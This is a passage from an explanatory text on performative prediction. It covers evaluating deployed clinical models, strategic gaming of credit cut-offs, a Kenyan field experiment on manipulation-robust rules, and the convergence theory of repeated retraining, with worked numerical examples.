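Effect = average outcome with the model − average outcome without it

In the radiotherapy example, using the model lowers survival from 50% to 40%. In the septic shock example, it lowers the rate of septic shock from 10% to 5.5%. The AUC rose for the radiotherapy model, which did harm, and fell for the septic shock model, which helped patients.

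Van Amsterdam and colleagues list conditions under which a change in AUC shows whether deployment helped or harmed patients. If everyone used to get treatment and the hospital withdraws it from patients with a poor prognosis, a higher AUC means harm. If nobody used to get it and the hospital gives it to high-risk patients, a lower AUC means benefit. This method works only in their simple setting, and they recommend it only for reviewing a model that a hospital deployed without a proper evaluation.

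Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is inexpensive, but it can't separate the model's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomized trial, with doctors or wards as the clusters. They add that guidance from US and European medicines regulators on monitoring deployed models mostly concerns predictive performance, which could improve even as more patients die.

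The main objection is that such trials are slow and expensive. Balcarcel and colleagues note that planning, enrolment and analysis can take years, by which time the patients, the treatments and the model may have changed. Fosset and colleagues add that the official definition of sepsis changed in 2016, which would have disrupted any sepsis trial under way at the time.

A trial needs more patients to detect a smaller effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in septic shock from 10% to 5.5%, it needs about 550 patients in each group. For a fall from 10% to 9%, it needs about 13,500 in each group. Randomizing by ward instead of by patient raises both numbers. A large hospital could quickly learn whether a model has a large effect, but detecting a small benefit or harm would take a trial across many hospitals.

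Fosset and colleagues propose trials that allow for updates to a model. In an adaptive platform trial, researchers add new versions of the model as additional groups and drop versions that do harm. Fosset and colleagues would also accept monitoring alone for low-risk models that have already done well at other hospitals. This is reasonable for a model that changes little about patients' care, but less so for one used to decide who gets a scarce treatment.

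Another option is a model that predicts each patient's outcome with and without treatment. For fast-growing tumours it would predict 40% survival with radiotherapy and 20% without, and for slow-growing ones 60% either way, so the hospital could see whom to treat. But estimating these figures requires either a trial of the treatment or the same untestable assumption as Ansari and colleagues' correction. Even a correct model might have no effect if doctors ignored it.

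So the objection is a strong reason not to run a full trial of every update, but only a weak reason to avoid randomized comparisons altogether. Hospital groups often introduce software in stages anyway, and choosing the order of wards at random adds little cost. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, wards that have the model are compared with wards still waiting for it, though the analysis has to allow for changes over time. The comparison ends when the last ward gets the model. To check later whether the benefit has lasted, a hospital could withhold the warnings from a few randomly chosen patients, but Ansari and colleagues note that this becomes harder to justify once doctors rely on the warnings.

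## How people adapt to a decision rule

Hospitals and banks often have to deploy a model to find out what data it will produce. In strategic classification, people change their features to get a better decision. If the deployer knows how much they value that decision and how much money or effort each change would take, it can calculate who will change and by how much, and so work out the distribution map beforehand. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider this behavior harder for a bank to fix than the effect of interest rates on default, because when applicants change their payment habits, the relationship the model learned between habits and repayment no longer holds.

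### A game with two moves

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe the situation as a game. The institution moves first and publishes a rule f, which accepts some combinations of features and rejects the rest. Each person then compares their natural features x with every alternative x′ and picks the one that maximizes

gain(f, x′) − cost(x, x′)

The gain is the value of acceptance if f accepts x′, and zero otherwise. Keeping one's natural features has no cost, so people whom the rule already accepts change nothing. Anyone else finds the lowest-cost features that the rule accepts, and adopts them if that cost is less than the value of acceptance. The institution wants as many people as possible to get the decision they deserve based on their natural features. Since it moves first and anticipates how people will respond, its best rule is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

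Suppose a loan is worth 100 to an applicant and each extra point of credit score costs 2 in fees and trouble. Applicants will then raise their scores by up to 50 points to qualify, assuming they go ahead when they would exactly break even. A bank has 1,000 applicants, five at each original score from 500 to 699. Those who started at 600 or more would repay a loan and the others would default, whether or not they raise their scores.

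| | Cut-off 600 | Cut-off 650 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scores of the people accepted | 550 and above | 600 and above |
| Loans | 750 | 500 |
| Defaults | 250 | 0 |
| People who raise their scores | 250, who all default | 250, who all repay |
| What they spend in total | 12,750 | 12,750 |

With a cut-off of 600, nobody in the new data shows a score between 550 and 599, and 255 people show exactly 600. Only 5 of those 255 repay, whereas everyone with a score of 600 in the old records repaid. A cut-off of 650 accounts for people raising their scores to qualify, so the bank again lends to exactly the people it wanted.

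The bank has to think ahead to find that cut-off. Suppose it starts with a cut-off of 600 instead, and raises it by a point whenever most of the people who land exactly on it default. It will stop at 625, where 125 of its 625 borrowers default. That cut-off is stable but well below the best one.

### The burden on the qualified

Under the higher cut-off, someone with a natural score of 620 has to pay 60 to get a loan that they would have got for nothing if nobody could game the score. Half of the creditworthy applicants are in this position, and they pay 51 on average. The bank's accuracy is perfect, but it doesn't measure these payments.

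An institution could count these costs. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, let a policymaker add people's spending on manipulation to the loss. They note that a firm may accept a rule that makes everyone waste effort on gaming a test, but someone concerned with social welfare may not. In the loan example, though, the extra term wouldn't help choose between the two cut-offs, because applicants spend 12,750 under either one. Under the lower cut-off, that money is spent by applicants who would default, to get loans they shouldn't have, while under the higher one it is spent by creditworthy applicants who only get back to where they started.

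### Gaming or improvement?

Hardt and colleagues' game treats every change as gaming, because it judges each decision by the features the person had before changing them. But some ways of raising a credit score, such as paying off debt, could also make default less likely. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) separates causal features, which change the true outcome when a person changes them, from proxies, which don't. For example, studying more to get into a university makes a student a better candidate, while moving to another school just for a higher class rank doesn't.

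The right cut-off depends on whether people are gaming the score or becoming more creditworthy. Suppose that raising a score to 600 by any means makes an applicant creditworthy. A cut-off of 600 then produces 750 loans, all of which are repaid, because every borrower either was already creditworthy or became so. A cut-off of 650, which was perfect when applicants were only gaming the score, would now turn away 250 people who could have become good borrowers.

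A bank can't tell from old records which situation it is in. Suppose that 90% of borrowers with savings repay, compared with 70% of those without. Savings might be the cause, because they carry people through a bad month, or a steady job might explain both the savings and the repayment. The old records fit both explanations equally well. Now suppose the bank starts to reward savings, and 200 typical borrowers who had no savings begin to save. If savings are the cause, 180 of them will repay instead of 140. If the job is the cause, only 140 will repay, but the bank will expect 180.

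The bank must therefore know whether a feature causes the outcome to predict whether rewarding it will improve the outcome. Podimata notes that Miller, Milli and Hardt, among others, study this using causal graphs, diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The bank could also run an experiment, paying a random group of borrowers to save and comparing their repayments with everyone else's.

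Another approach is to use only causal features, so that people who respond to the rule do something useful. Björkegren and colleagues cite Kleinberg and Raghavan for this idea and give the example of an exam that leads students to learn. But the institution then gives up proxies that may predict well, and people can still game the way it measures a causal feature. For example, a student can raise an exam mark by memorizing past papers instead of learning the subject.

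In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a behaviour is gaming. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people listed qualifying for a larger loan among their top five reasons for saving in digital accounts. This is gaming if the savings don't make them more likely to repay, but we can't determine that from their reasons for saving.

### What people know and what they can afford

The loan calculation assumed that applicants know the cut-off, respond in the best possible way, and all face a cost that the bank knows. None of this is quite true of real applicants.

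How far applicants will raise their scores depends partly on what they know about the rule. Suppose they think the cut-off is equally likely to be 600 or 650. A score of 600 then gives a half chance of a loan, which is worth 50, so people below 600 will raise their scores by at most 25 points to reach it, half as many as if they were certain of the cut-off. None of them will go on to 650, because that would cost another 100 for another half chance. This uncertainty helps the bank if the real cut-off is 600, because there are only 125 defaults instead of 250. But if the real cut-off is 650, creditworthy people with scores from 600 to 624 will no longer find it worthwhile to reach 650, and the bank will reject all 125 of them.

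The effect of uncertainty depends on the form of the reward. If a payment rises steadily with a feature, people respond to the rate they expect, and uncertainty about the rate makes no difference unless they dislike risk. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, point out that a policymaker could exploit people's dislike of risk by keeping the rule vague, but people would then not know how the institution was judging them. Podimata writes that no model of partly informed applicants has become standard.

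A decision rule may not stay secret. Hardt and colleagues warn that it can leak and that outsiders can often infer it from its decisions. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula for deciding who could get benefits, and the resulting manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a phone-based lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. People also act on guesses about what a rule rewards. When researchers in Indonesia added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census, people under-reported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer.

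People also differ in how well they can respond, and this can do more damage than gaming itself. If half of the applicants at each score can't raise it, a cut-off of 600 leads to 125 defaults by people who gamed the score. A cut-off of 650 leads to none, but the bank rejects 125 creditworthy people who couldn't game it. Every cut-off in between also produces 125 mistakes, divided between the two kinds, so the bank can only change who suffers from them.

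If everyone can game a rule equally well, the institution can allow for it. Differences in that ability destroy information, because a high score could come from a good applicant or from someone who is good at gaming. The exception is when gaming is easier for the people the institution wants to accept, in which case it can make the rule more accurate. Suppose gaining a point takes creditworthy applicants 1 unit of effort and everyone else 4. A cut-off of 625 then accepts all the creditworthy applicants and nobody else, and no creditworthy applicant needs more than 25 units of effort to reach it.

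The final assumption is that the institution knows the costs. If the bank sets a cut-off of 650 because it thinks a point costs 2, but a point really costs 1, people will climb 100 points and the 250 defaults will return. If a point costs 4, people will climb only 25 points and the bank will reject 125 creditworthy applicants.

A rough estimate of what it costs people to change their features may still be better than ignoring those costs. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from a Brazilian social network, using a cost function meant to reflect the revenue spammers lose by changing their messages. It beat a standard classifier even when the costs were somewhat wrong and there was only a little gaming. To show how standard methods can fail, Björkegren and colleagues (2020) simulated a case where the best predictor was also the easiest feature to change. The squared loss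 of ordinary regression rose from 0.27 to 3,961 once people responded. The loss was 1.9 for a rule that correctly anticipated the response, and 10.8 for a rule that assumed costs twice as high as the real ones and ignored how changing one feature affects the cost of changing another.

### When the best rule is hard to compute

The bank can find the best cut-off for a single score by trying all 200. With many features, there are too many possible rules to try, and whether a faster method exists depends on the costs.

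Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for what they call separable costs. In the simplest version, every combination of features has a price, and a person who changes pays only the difference. If a university counts the books in applicants' homes, a family that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for 50 books. Two people whose features have the same price can reach any other combination at the same cost, so any rule will treat them alike once they have responded. The institution therefore only needs to choose a threshold price and accept everyone whose features are above it.

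This method can come arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy, but that accuracy may be poor if the cost of people's features is only weakly related to what the institution wants to know. The assumption about costs is also strong. It implies that a family could swap its books for private lessons of the same price at no loss, but nobody can trade away ten years in the same job like this.

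Hardt and colleagues prove that when the cost function for changing features is unrestricted, finding the best rule, or one very close to it, is NP-hard. A method that was fast in every case would therefore also give fast solutions to a large family of other problems that have no known fast method. The result holds even if the institution knows the correct decision for every person. The problem is hard because accepting one combination of features attracts everyone who would gain by imitating it, so the institution can't decide on each combination separately.

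For example, suppose 30 creditworthy people have features A, another 30 have features B, and 50 people who would default have features C. Only those with C can change their features, and they can imitate either A or B.

| Rule | Creditworthy people rejected | Defaulters accepted | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Accept only A (or only B) | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Accept only C | 60 | 50 | 110 |
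| Accept A and B | 0 | 50 | 50 |

If a bank starts by rejecting everyone, no single change to its rule helps, although accepting both A and B would. A bank that improved its rule one decision at a time would get stuck at this local optimum.

The bank might settle for a local optimum, but even that can be hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that finding one is PLS-hard. PLS is a class of problems in which step-by-step improvement eventually ends, but no known method solves the hardest of them quickly in every case.

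Both results concern the worst case, and an institution can avoid them by considering only simple rules, though a more complicated rule might do better. The researchers who tested strategic classification in the field considered only weighted sums of at most three features.

### A field experiment in Kenya

In Kenya, many lenders decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. In 2018 about 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Björkegren and colleagues built an app that imitated these lenders and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations barred the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid people according to what it predicted about them. The researchers knew of no earlier study that had tested rules designed to withstand gaming on people with a real incentive to game them.

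The researchers first had to measure the costs. In some weeks the app paid people regardless of what they did, which showed their natural behaviour. In others it rewarded a single randomly chosen behaviour, for instance with 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The model assumes that the cost of a change grows with its square, so a person who earns β for each extra unit of a behaviour changes it by β/c, where c measures how hard it is to change. Sending texts was easy to change, with c at about 0.035. Making calls was harder, at 0.48, and receiving them harder still, at 1.11. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th. (Björkegren and colleagues describe these costs as separable in Hardt and colleagues' sense, but Hardt and colleagues themselves exclude squared distances, so their guarantee doesn't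 apply.)

The app then offered rewards of up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, for using a phone like a certain kind of person, such as a high earner. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a standard rule or a robust one that accounted for the expected gaming. They also randomized whether participants learned only which kind of person to imitate or saw the whole formula and a calculator for testing different behaviours.

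The standard rule for income paid 0.625 cents for each call a person made and deducted 0.395 cents for each text they sent. The formula predicts that a typical person would respond by making about 1.3 more calls and sending 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule kept most of the reward for calls but cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents. It also removed the standard rule's small reward for incoming texts and added a small deduction for texts in the evening.

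The researchers measured each rule's error as the typical gap between what it paid people and what their real characteristics should have earned them. Averaged over all the targets, the errors were:

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the formula raised the standard rule's error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule's error was only 9.3% above that of the secret standard rule and 11% above that of the secret robust rule. The difference between the two disclosed rules, $0.51, was statistically significant (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was $0.19, which could easily be chance. When nobody had a reason to game the rules, the robust rule's error was only 2% higher than the standard rule's.

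Participants who knew only the target were poor at guessing the formula. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction that the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% for those who saw the formula. Even with the formula, only 16.7% of the changes were both in the rewarded direction and statistically significant. So the assumption that people know the rule and respond to it was roughly right only after the formula was disclosed, at least over a single week, which is much less time than the months that the fraudster with the 30 SIM cards had.

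The assumption about costs did less well. The model predicted that disclosure would raise the standard rule's error to $7.78, far above the actual $4.64, although its prediction for the robust rule ($4.02) was close. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, accept that the model can be too pessimistic about standard rules. They argue that it works by avoiding rules that are easy to game, so it may not need precise costs. A test of a cheaper way to estimate costs gives this some support. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The costs implied by these guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations for income, a rule based on the guesses achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that the measured costs allowed, but for intelligence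 there was no improvement.

The experiment is better evidence about gaming than about useful prediction. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. Paying everyone the same amount, which nobody can game, would have had an error only about 1% higher than that of the best weighted sum of phone behaviours in weeks without gaming. The stakes were also small. Nobody's income rose because they made more phone calls, so the experiment didn't test how a robust rule would perform where some people respond to it by really improving.

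## When repeated retraining settles down

The researchers in Kenya ran experiments to find out how strongly people would respond to a rule. Most deployers skip this step and just deploy a model, collect new data, refit the model and deploy it again, for as long as the system is in use. The bank that raised its cut-off one point at a time until it stopped at 625 followed a simple version of this procedure.

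Perdomo and colleagues call it repeated risk minimization. In each round, the deployer chooses the best model for the data that the last model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ), where G(φ) is the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(φ))

A stable model is one that G returns unchanged. For the biased coin, with μ and ε both 0.2, the best model for φ's data was μ + εφ, so G(φ) = 0.2 + 0.2φ. A bank that starts with a neutral score gets this sequence:

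| Retrainings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.248 | 0.2496 |
| Distance from 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0004 |

Each retraining removes four-fifths of the remaining distance to the stable model, so the starting point hardly matters. If the bank started from θ = 1, three retrainings would give 0.4, 0.28 and 0.256, approaching the stable value of 0.25.

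### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if three conditions hold and the influence ratio ρ = εβ/γ is below 1.

The sensitivity ε must be finite. The loss must be smooth, so that moving a case by one unit changes the loss's slope in θ by at most β. It must also be strongly convex, which means it curves upwards in every direction at a rate of at least γ.

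The proof bounds how far apart the retrained models G(θ) and G(φ) can be when the deployed models θ and φ are a distance d apart.

1. By sensitivity, the two models' data differ by at most εd.
2. G(φ) is at the bottom of the bowl for φ's data, where the average slope is zero. Keep this model but switch to θ's data. By smoothness, the slope there is now at most β × εd.
3. G(θ) is at the bottom of the bowl for θ's data. By strong convexity, the slope rises by at least γ for each unit of distance from the bottom. A model where the slope is at most βεd is therefore within βεd/γ of G(θ).

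So G(θ) and G(φ) are at most ρd apart. (If the best model is at the edge of the allowed range, the slope there need not be zero, but a similar argument works.) For the coin, β and γ are both 2, and the retrained models are exactly 0.2d apart.

When ρ is below 1, G brings every pair of models closer together by at least a fixed factor, which makes it a contraction. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one stable model. There can't be two, because retraining would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together. Repeated retraining converges to the stable model, because each change is at most ρ times the previous one, so the changes have a finite sum.

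The deployer needs at most ln(d₀/δ)/(1 − ρ) rounds to get from a distance d₀ to within a distance δ of the stable model. For the coin and δ = 0.001, this bound is seven rounds, although four are enough. With ρ at 0.9, the same 250-fold reduction in distance can take 53 rounds, or more than 13 years for a bank that retrains every quarter. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that some problems are this slow, so nobody can prove a faster rate from the same conditions.

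### What goes wrong without each condition

Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each condition. To show why strong convexity matters, they use the loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and y = εθ. We can read this as a navigation service that sends every driver down the left road at θ = 1 and down the right road at θ = −1, where y is how much longer the left road took than the right.

An even split, θ = 0, is stable. But if the service starts by sending slightly more drivers left, the left road is slower, and the best plan for that day's data is to send everyone right. The next day the right road is slower, so the best plan is to send everyone left, and the service alternates between θ = 1 and θ = −1 forever. This happens even if all the traffic together slows a road by only a second. The loss is linear in θ, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range, and a tiny change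 in the data can move it to the other end.

Adding a penalty of (γ/2)θ² changes the loss from a straight line to a parabola. If β = 1 and ε = 0.1, a penalty with γ = 0.2 gives ρ = 0.5, and repeated retraining moves θ through 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on towards zero. With γ = 0.05, ρ is 2 and the service's θ still alternates between 1 and −1.

Repeated retraining can fail to settle if the loss is not smooth. In the counterexample, the loss has a kink because it adds a bowl-shaped term, lowest at θ = 1, to a steep term that decreases as yθ decreases, until yθ reaches −1, and is flat below that. Suppose deploying a model θ makes y = 0.1θ. After θ = 2 is deployed, y is 0.2, and retraining picks −5, the closest model to 1 at which the steep term is at its minimum. After −5 is deployed, y is −0.5 and the closest such model is 2, so retraining alternates between the two.

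To show that ρ must be below 1, they use squared loss and an outcome of y = 1 + εθ, for which ρ = ε. Retraining from θ = 0 gives:

| ε | Models after each retraining | Stable model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | 2 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | None |
| 2 | 1, 3, 7, 15 | −1 |

The case without finite sensitivity came up earlier, as the outcome that jumps from 1 to 0 when θ reaches 1/2.

These examples show that the theorem needs all its conditions, but retraining can still converge in particular cases that don't meet them. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the assumed limits on a model's influence "patently false in practice", arguing that D(θ) is discontinuous whenever people act on a prediction by applying a cut-off.

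A cut-off can change individual students' chances abruptly while D(θ), the distribution for the whole population, changes gradually. Suppose students' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and crossing the cut-off changes a student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points. Raising every score by 0.01 moves 1% of students across the cut-off and changes 0.05% of outcomes, so the sensitivity is 0.05. D(θ) jumps only when many people have the same score, as in the example where everyone gets the same prediction.

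### A credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a credit dataset from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. They used records of 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted, with ten features for each person. The bank fits a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability of default. Before each refit, applicants change three features: how much of their available credit they use, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans. The response rule is

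new feature = original feature − ε × the model's weight on that feature

This is the best response for people who want a lower score and whose costs grow with the square of the change. The change doesn't affect whether they default.

Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when it was large. In a version with only two features, both of which people could change, the model moved back and forth without settling when ε was large. Of the values tried, only ε = 0.01 was small enough for the theorem to guarantee convergence. Perdomo and colleagues also traced the loss round by round at a much larger value, ε = 80.

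If a feature has a weight of 0.5, applicants would change it by 0.005 standard deviations at ε = 0.01, and no bank would notice. At ε = 80, they would have to change it by 40 standard deviations, which is impossible. The guarantee therefore covers only a negligible amount of gaming in this simulation.

But retraining can work far outside the guaranteed range. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) used the same simulator with ε at 100, about 10,000 times the theorem's limit, and still found the stable model by retraining until it converged. The theorem's limit is so low because the proof assumes the worst case at every step, with the data moving as far as they can, in the direction that changes the slope most, where the bowl is flattest. Real data can be much more favorable, but a bank couldn't know this beforehand. The simulation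 also doesn't show how real applicants behave, because a formula generated their responses.

### Gradient steps and the cost of deployment

Refitting a large model from scratch is expensive, so a deployer may prefer to adjust the current one. In repeated gradient descent, the deployer works out the slope of the loss on the current data and moves the parameters a short way downhill:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × (slope at θₜ)

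Here η is the step size. For the coin, the slope is 1.6θ − 0.4. Starting from 0 with η = 0.25, the bank gets 0.1, 0.16, 0.196 and 0.218, again approaching 0.25. This slope treats the data as fixed. The slope of the performative risk is 1.2θ − 0.4, and following it would lead to the optimal model, 0.333. But the bank can't calculate that slope without knowing how the data would change.

Perdomo and colleagues could prove convergence for gradient descent only over a smaller range of sensitivities than for full retraining, and they asked whether the difference was real. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that gradient descent with a small enough step converges whenever ρ is below 1, just as full retraining does. Their proof assumed that the stable model is not at the edge of the allowed range, an assumption that Lee and Zrnic later removed.

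Both procedures assume that the deployer sees the whole distribution. When the deployer has only samples, Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee that full retraining gets within δ of the stable model requires ρ to be below 1/2. It also requires a sample size in each round proportional to (1/δ)ᵐ, where m is the number of features plus one for the outcome. With ten features, halving δ would take 2,048 times as many cases per round.

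Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoid this explosion by taking one small gradient step for each new case. Under greedy deployment, the deployer releases the updated model after every case. Under lazy deployment, the deployer makes many updates before each release, and more each time. Both methods converge if ρ is below 1 and the gradients are not too noisy.

To reduce the expected squared distance 100-fold, greedy deployment needs roughly 100 times as many cases and 100 times as many deployments. Lazy deployment needs about 1,000 times as many cases but only 10 times as many deployments, if the wait between deployments grows with the square of the round number. In simulations, greedy deployment did better when the model's influence was weak, and lazy deployment did better when it was strong. When the influence is strong, greedy deployment keeps changing the data before the model has learned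 much from them.

The number of deployments often matters more than the number of data points. Farina and Perdomo give the example of a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can replace its model only a few dozen times a year. Their method finds a random mixture of models that is stable on average. If ρ is at most 1, the average of those models' parameters is also a stable model, to within the desired accuracy. The number of deployments the method needs doesn't grow as ρ approaches 1, but it does grow with the number of parameters, so the method would suit a scorecard with ten weights but not a neural network with millions.

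A deployer who knows that the response is linear may need only two retrainings. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows how to calculate the stable model from the first two changes. For the coin these are 0.2 and 0.04, so ε must be 0.04/0.2 = 0.2, and the stable model is 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25. Sampling error limits the method's usefulness. With 400 tosses per round, the standard error of the estimated ε would be about 0.16, and a third retraining would give a more precise estimate of the stable model than this calculation. The calculation is more useful when ρ is close to 1 and ordinary retraining would take dozens of rounds.

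### Neural networks and old data

The 2020 theorem doesn't cover neural networks, because their loss is not strongly convex in the parameters. Khorsandi and colleagues, building on a 2023 paper by Mofakhami and others, place the conditions on the model's predictions instead. Squared loss is strongly convex in the prediction for any kind of model. They also measure changes in the data by chi-squared divergence, which compares how common each kind of case is under two models. Retraining then converges if √ε × M/γ is below 1, where ε is the sensitivity of the data to changes in the predictions, M is the steepest slope of the loss in the prediction, and γ is the curvature of the loss in the prediction.

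The theorem still makes strong assumptions. The divergence is infinite if one model produces kinds of cases that another never does. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best available model, which ordinary training can't guarantee, and that the average of any two available prediction functions is also available, which is usually false for a neural network of fixed size.

Khorsandi and colleagues also show that a deployer can sometimes converge faster by keeping old data. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' example of a travel-time forecast shows why. Suppose rain adds 12 minutes to a trip, but each extra minute in the forecast keeps enough drivers at home to cut the delay by 0.9 minutes. If the forecast adds *a* minutes for rain, the real delay is 12 − 0.9*a* minutes, and the stable forecast is about 6.3 minutes. The table compares retraining on the latest round with retraining on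 the last two, starting from a forecast that ignores rain.

| Retraining | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 12 | 1.2 | 10.9 | 2.2 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 9.3 |
| Last two rounds | 12 | 6.6 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 6.4 |

Including old data helps when each retraining overshoots the stable model, because averaging cancels much of the error. For a self-fulfilling forecast, such as a credit score, retraining approaches the stable model from one side, so old data slow it down.

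In a credit-scoring simulation by Khorsandi and colleagues, using two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved the change in loss after each early deployment. Using more rounds helped further, but by less each time. But for some problems that meet the 2020 conditions, no mixture of past data reduces the distance by a factor better than ρ/2 per round.

### Slow responses and outside change

The 2020 theorem assumes that people have fully responded to each model before the next retraining. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj let the response depend on the population's current state. They proved that retraining can still converge when people respond gradually, under a similar limit on sensitivity.

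However, if people respond slowly to a model, retraining can appear to have finished before it has. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that retraining reaches the stable model only in the limit, so in practice deployers stop when the updates become small enough. Suppose that in each round the scores' effect on the coin's borrowers moves only 5% of the way towards its full strength. The first retraining gives 0.2, as before, and the second gives 0.202. A bank that stops when the change is below 0.005 would stop at 0.202, although the stable model is 0.25.

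Even when people respond at once, a model that changes only slightly when retrained may not be close to its stable point. If the last change was c, the remaining distance to that point can be as large as cρ/(1 − ρ). When ρ is 0.9, this is nine times the last change.

When outside events also change the data, the stable model that retraining approaches can move. In Lee and Zrnic's model, where a share α of the data is beyond the deployed model's influence, each retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − α)ρ. Retraining therefore converges as long as (1 − α)ρ is below 1, but outside events may then move the stable model again.

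Suppose a worsening economy raises the coin's μ by 0.01 each round. The stable model then rises by 0.0125 a round, and the bank's model ends up about 0.016 behind it. If ε were 0.8 instead of 0.2, the stable model would rise by 0.05 a round and the bank's model would end up 0.25 behind. The gap is larger because a stronger influence makes the stable model move faster and retraining catch up more slowly.

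Lee and Zrnic tested repeated retraining with data on 30,000 credit-card customers and a simulated response. The larger the part of the data that the model doesn't influence, the worse retraining did when that part changed at random each round, and the better it did when that part stayed the same, because a fixed component steadies the data.

### How precise is the result?

A deployer may also want a confidence interval for the stable model, for example to judge whether a new credit-score cut-off really differs from the old one. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, point out that the usual interval omits a source of error. If this round's sample happens to push the model too high, the bank deploys a model that is too high, and this affects the next round's data. For a single parameter near the stable model,

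variance after retraining = g² × (variance before) + sampling variance of the new round

where g is how far the retrained model moves per unit change in the deployed one. For the coin, g = 0.2, and the inherited error widens the interval by only 2%. With g = 0.9, the correct interval is 2.3 times as wide as the usual one.

One test used a simulated lending market in which higher interest rates drive away low-risk borrowers. With strong feedback, a 95% interval from a single refit contained the stable model in only 4.43% of 10,000 runs. The intervals missed mainly because the first refit estimated the best model for the original borrowers, which was far from the stable one, and not because of sampling error. After 20 rounds, the model that noise-free retraining would have reached fell inside 88.8% of the intervals that ignored error inherited from earlier rounds, compared with 94.7% of the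 corrected intervals.

Inherited error made little difference in three tests with weaker feedback. One tested a system that learns whether to send questions to a language model's fast or slow mode, with the mode that gave the better answer as the training label. But intervals from a single refit contained the stable model only 80% to 85% of the time in those tests, so retraining more than once was worthwhile.

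Unless the deployer already knows how the data respond, Gao and colleagues' correction method requires deploying an extra, slightly altered model for every parameter in each round. To cover the stable model, the deployer must also widen the interval by an upper bound on the remaining distance to that model, which depends on ρ.

### What convergence is worth

Once retraining has converged, the deployer can keep using the same model, at least until something else changes the data. That model can also be the best one possible. In the travel-time example, a forecast of 6.3 extra minutes produces a delay of exactly 6.3 minutes, so no other forecast could be more accurate.

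But the stable model can be a bad one, as it was for the shop and for the hospital that withheld radiotherapy. The shop's ρ was 0.75, so by the theorem the manager's cuts must converge, in this case to no promotion and no profit.

Lee and Zrnic measure retraining by its "stability regret", the total extra loss compared with deploying the stable model in every round. This is a sensible measure of how well a deployer keeps up with a changing stable model, but it doesn't show whether the stable model was worth following. A shop manager who ignored the data and left promotion at 10 would do better than the stable model, with a stability regret of −25 per round.

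The speed of convergence gives a deployer a lower bound on the influence ratio ρ. Each change is at most ρ times the previous one, so ρ is at least the ratio between successive changes. The shop's first two cuts were 2 and 1.5, so its ρ is at least 0.75. Miller and colleagues showed, under their further condition, that the performative risk is convex for ρ up to 1/2, so their result does not cover the shop. The manager could have treated this as a reason to try more promotion before cutting again. It would not have shown that more promotion would pay, since the ratio in the travel-time example is 0.9 and the stable forecast there is the best one.

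## Retraining when the model's influence is strong

The convergence theorem covers only influence ratios below 1. Above that, people usually worry about a runaway loop, in which a model's predictions produce records that seem to confirm them and each retraining makes the predictions more extreme. In the standard example, a police department uses its crime records to decide where to send patrols, the patrols record the crimes they come across, and the new records go into the next forecast.

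### Patrols that follow their own records

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop as an urn. One officer covers two areas, A and B, and the urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area that matches its colour. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn. Any crimes in the other area go unrecorded that day.

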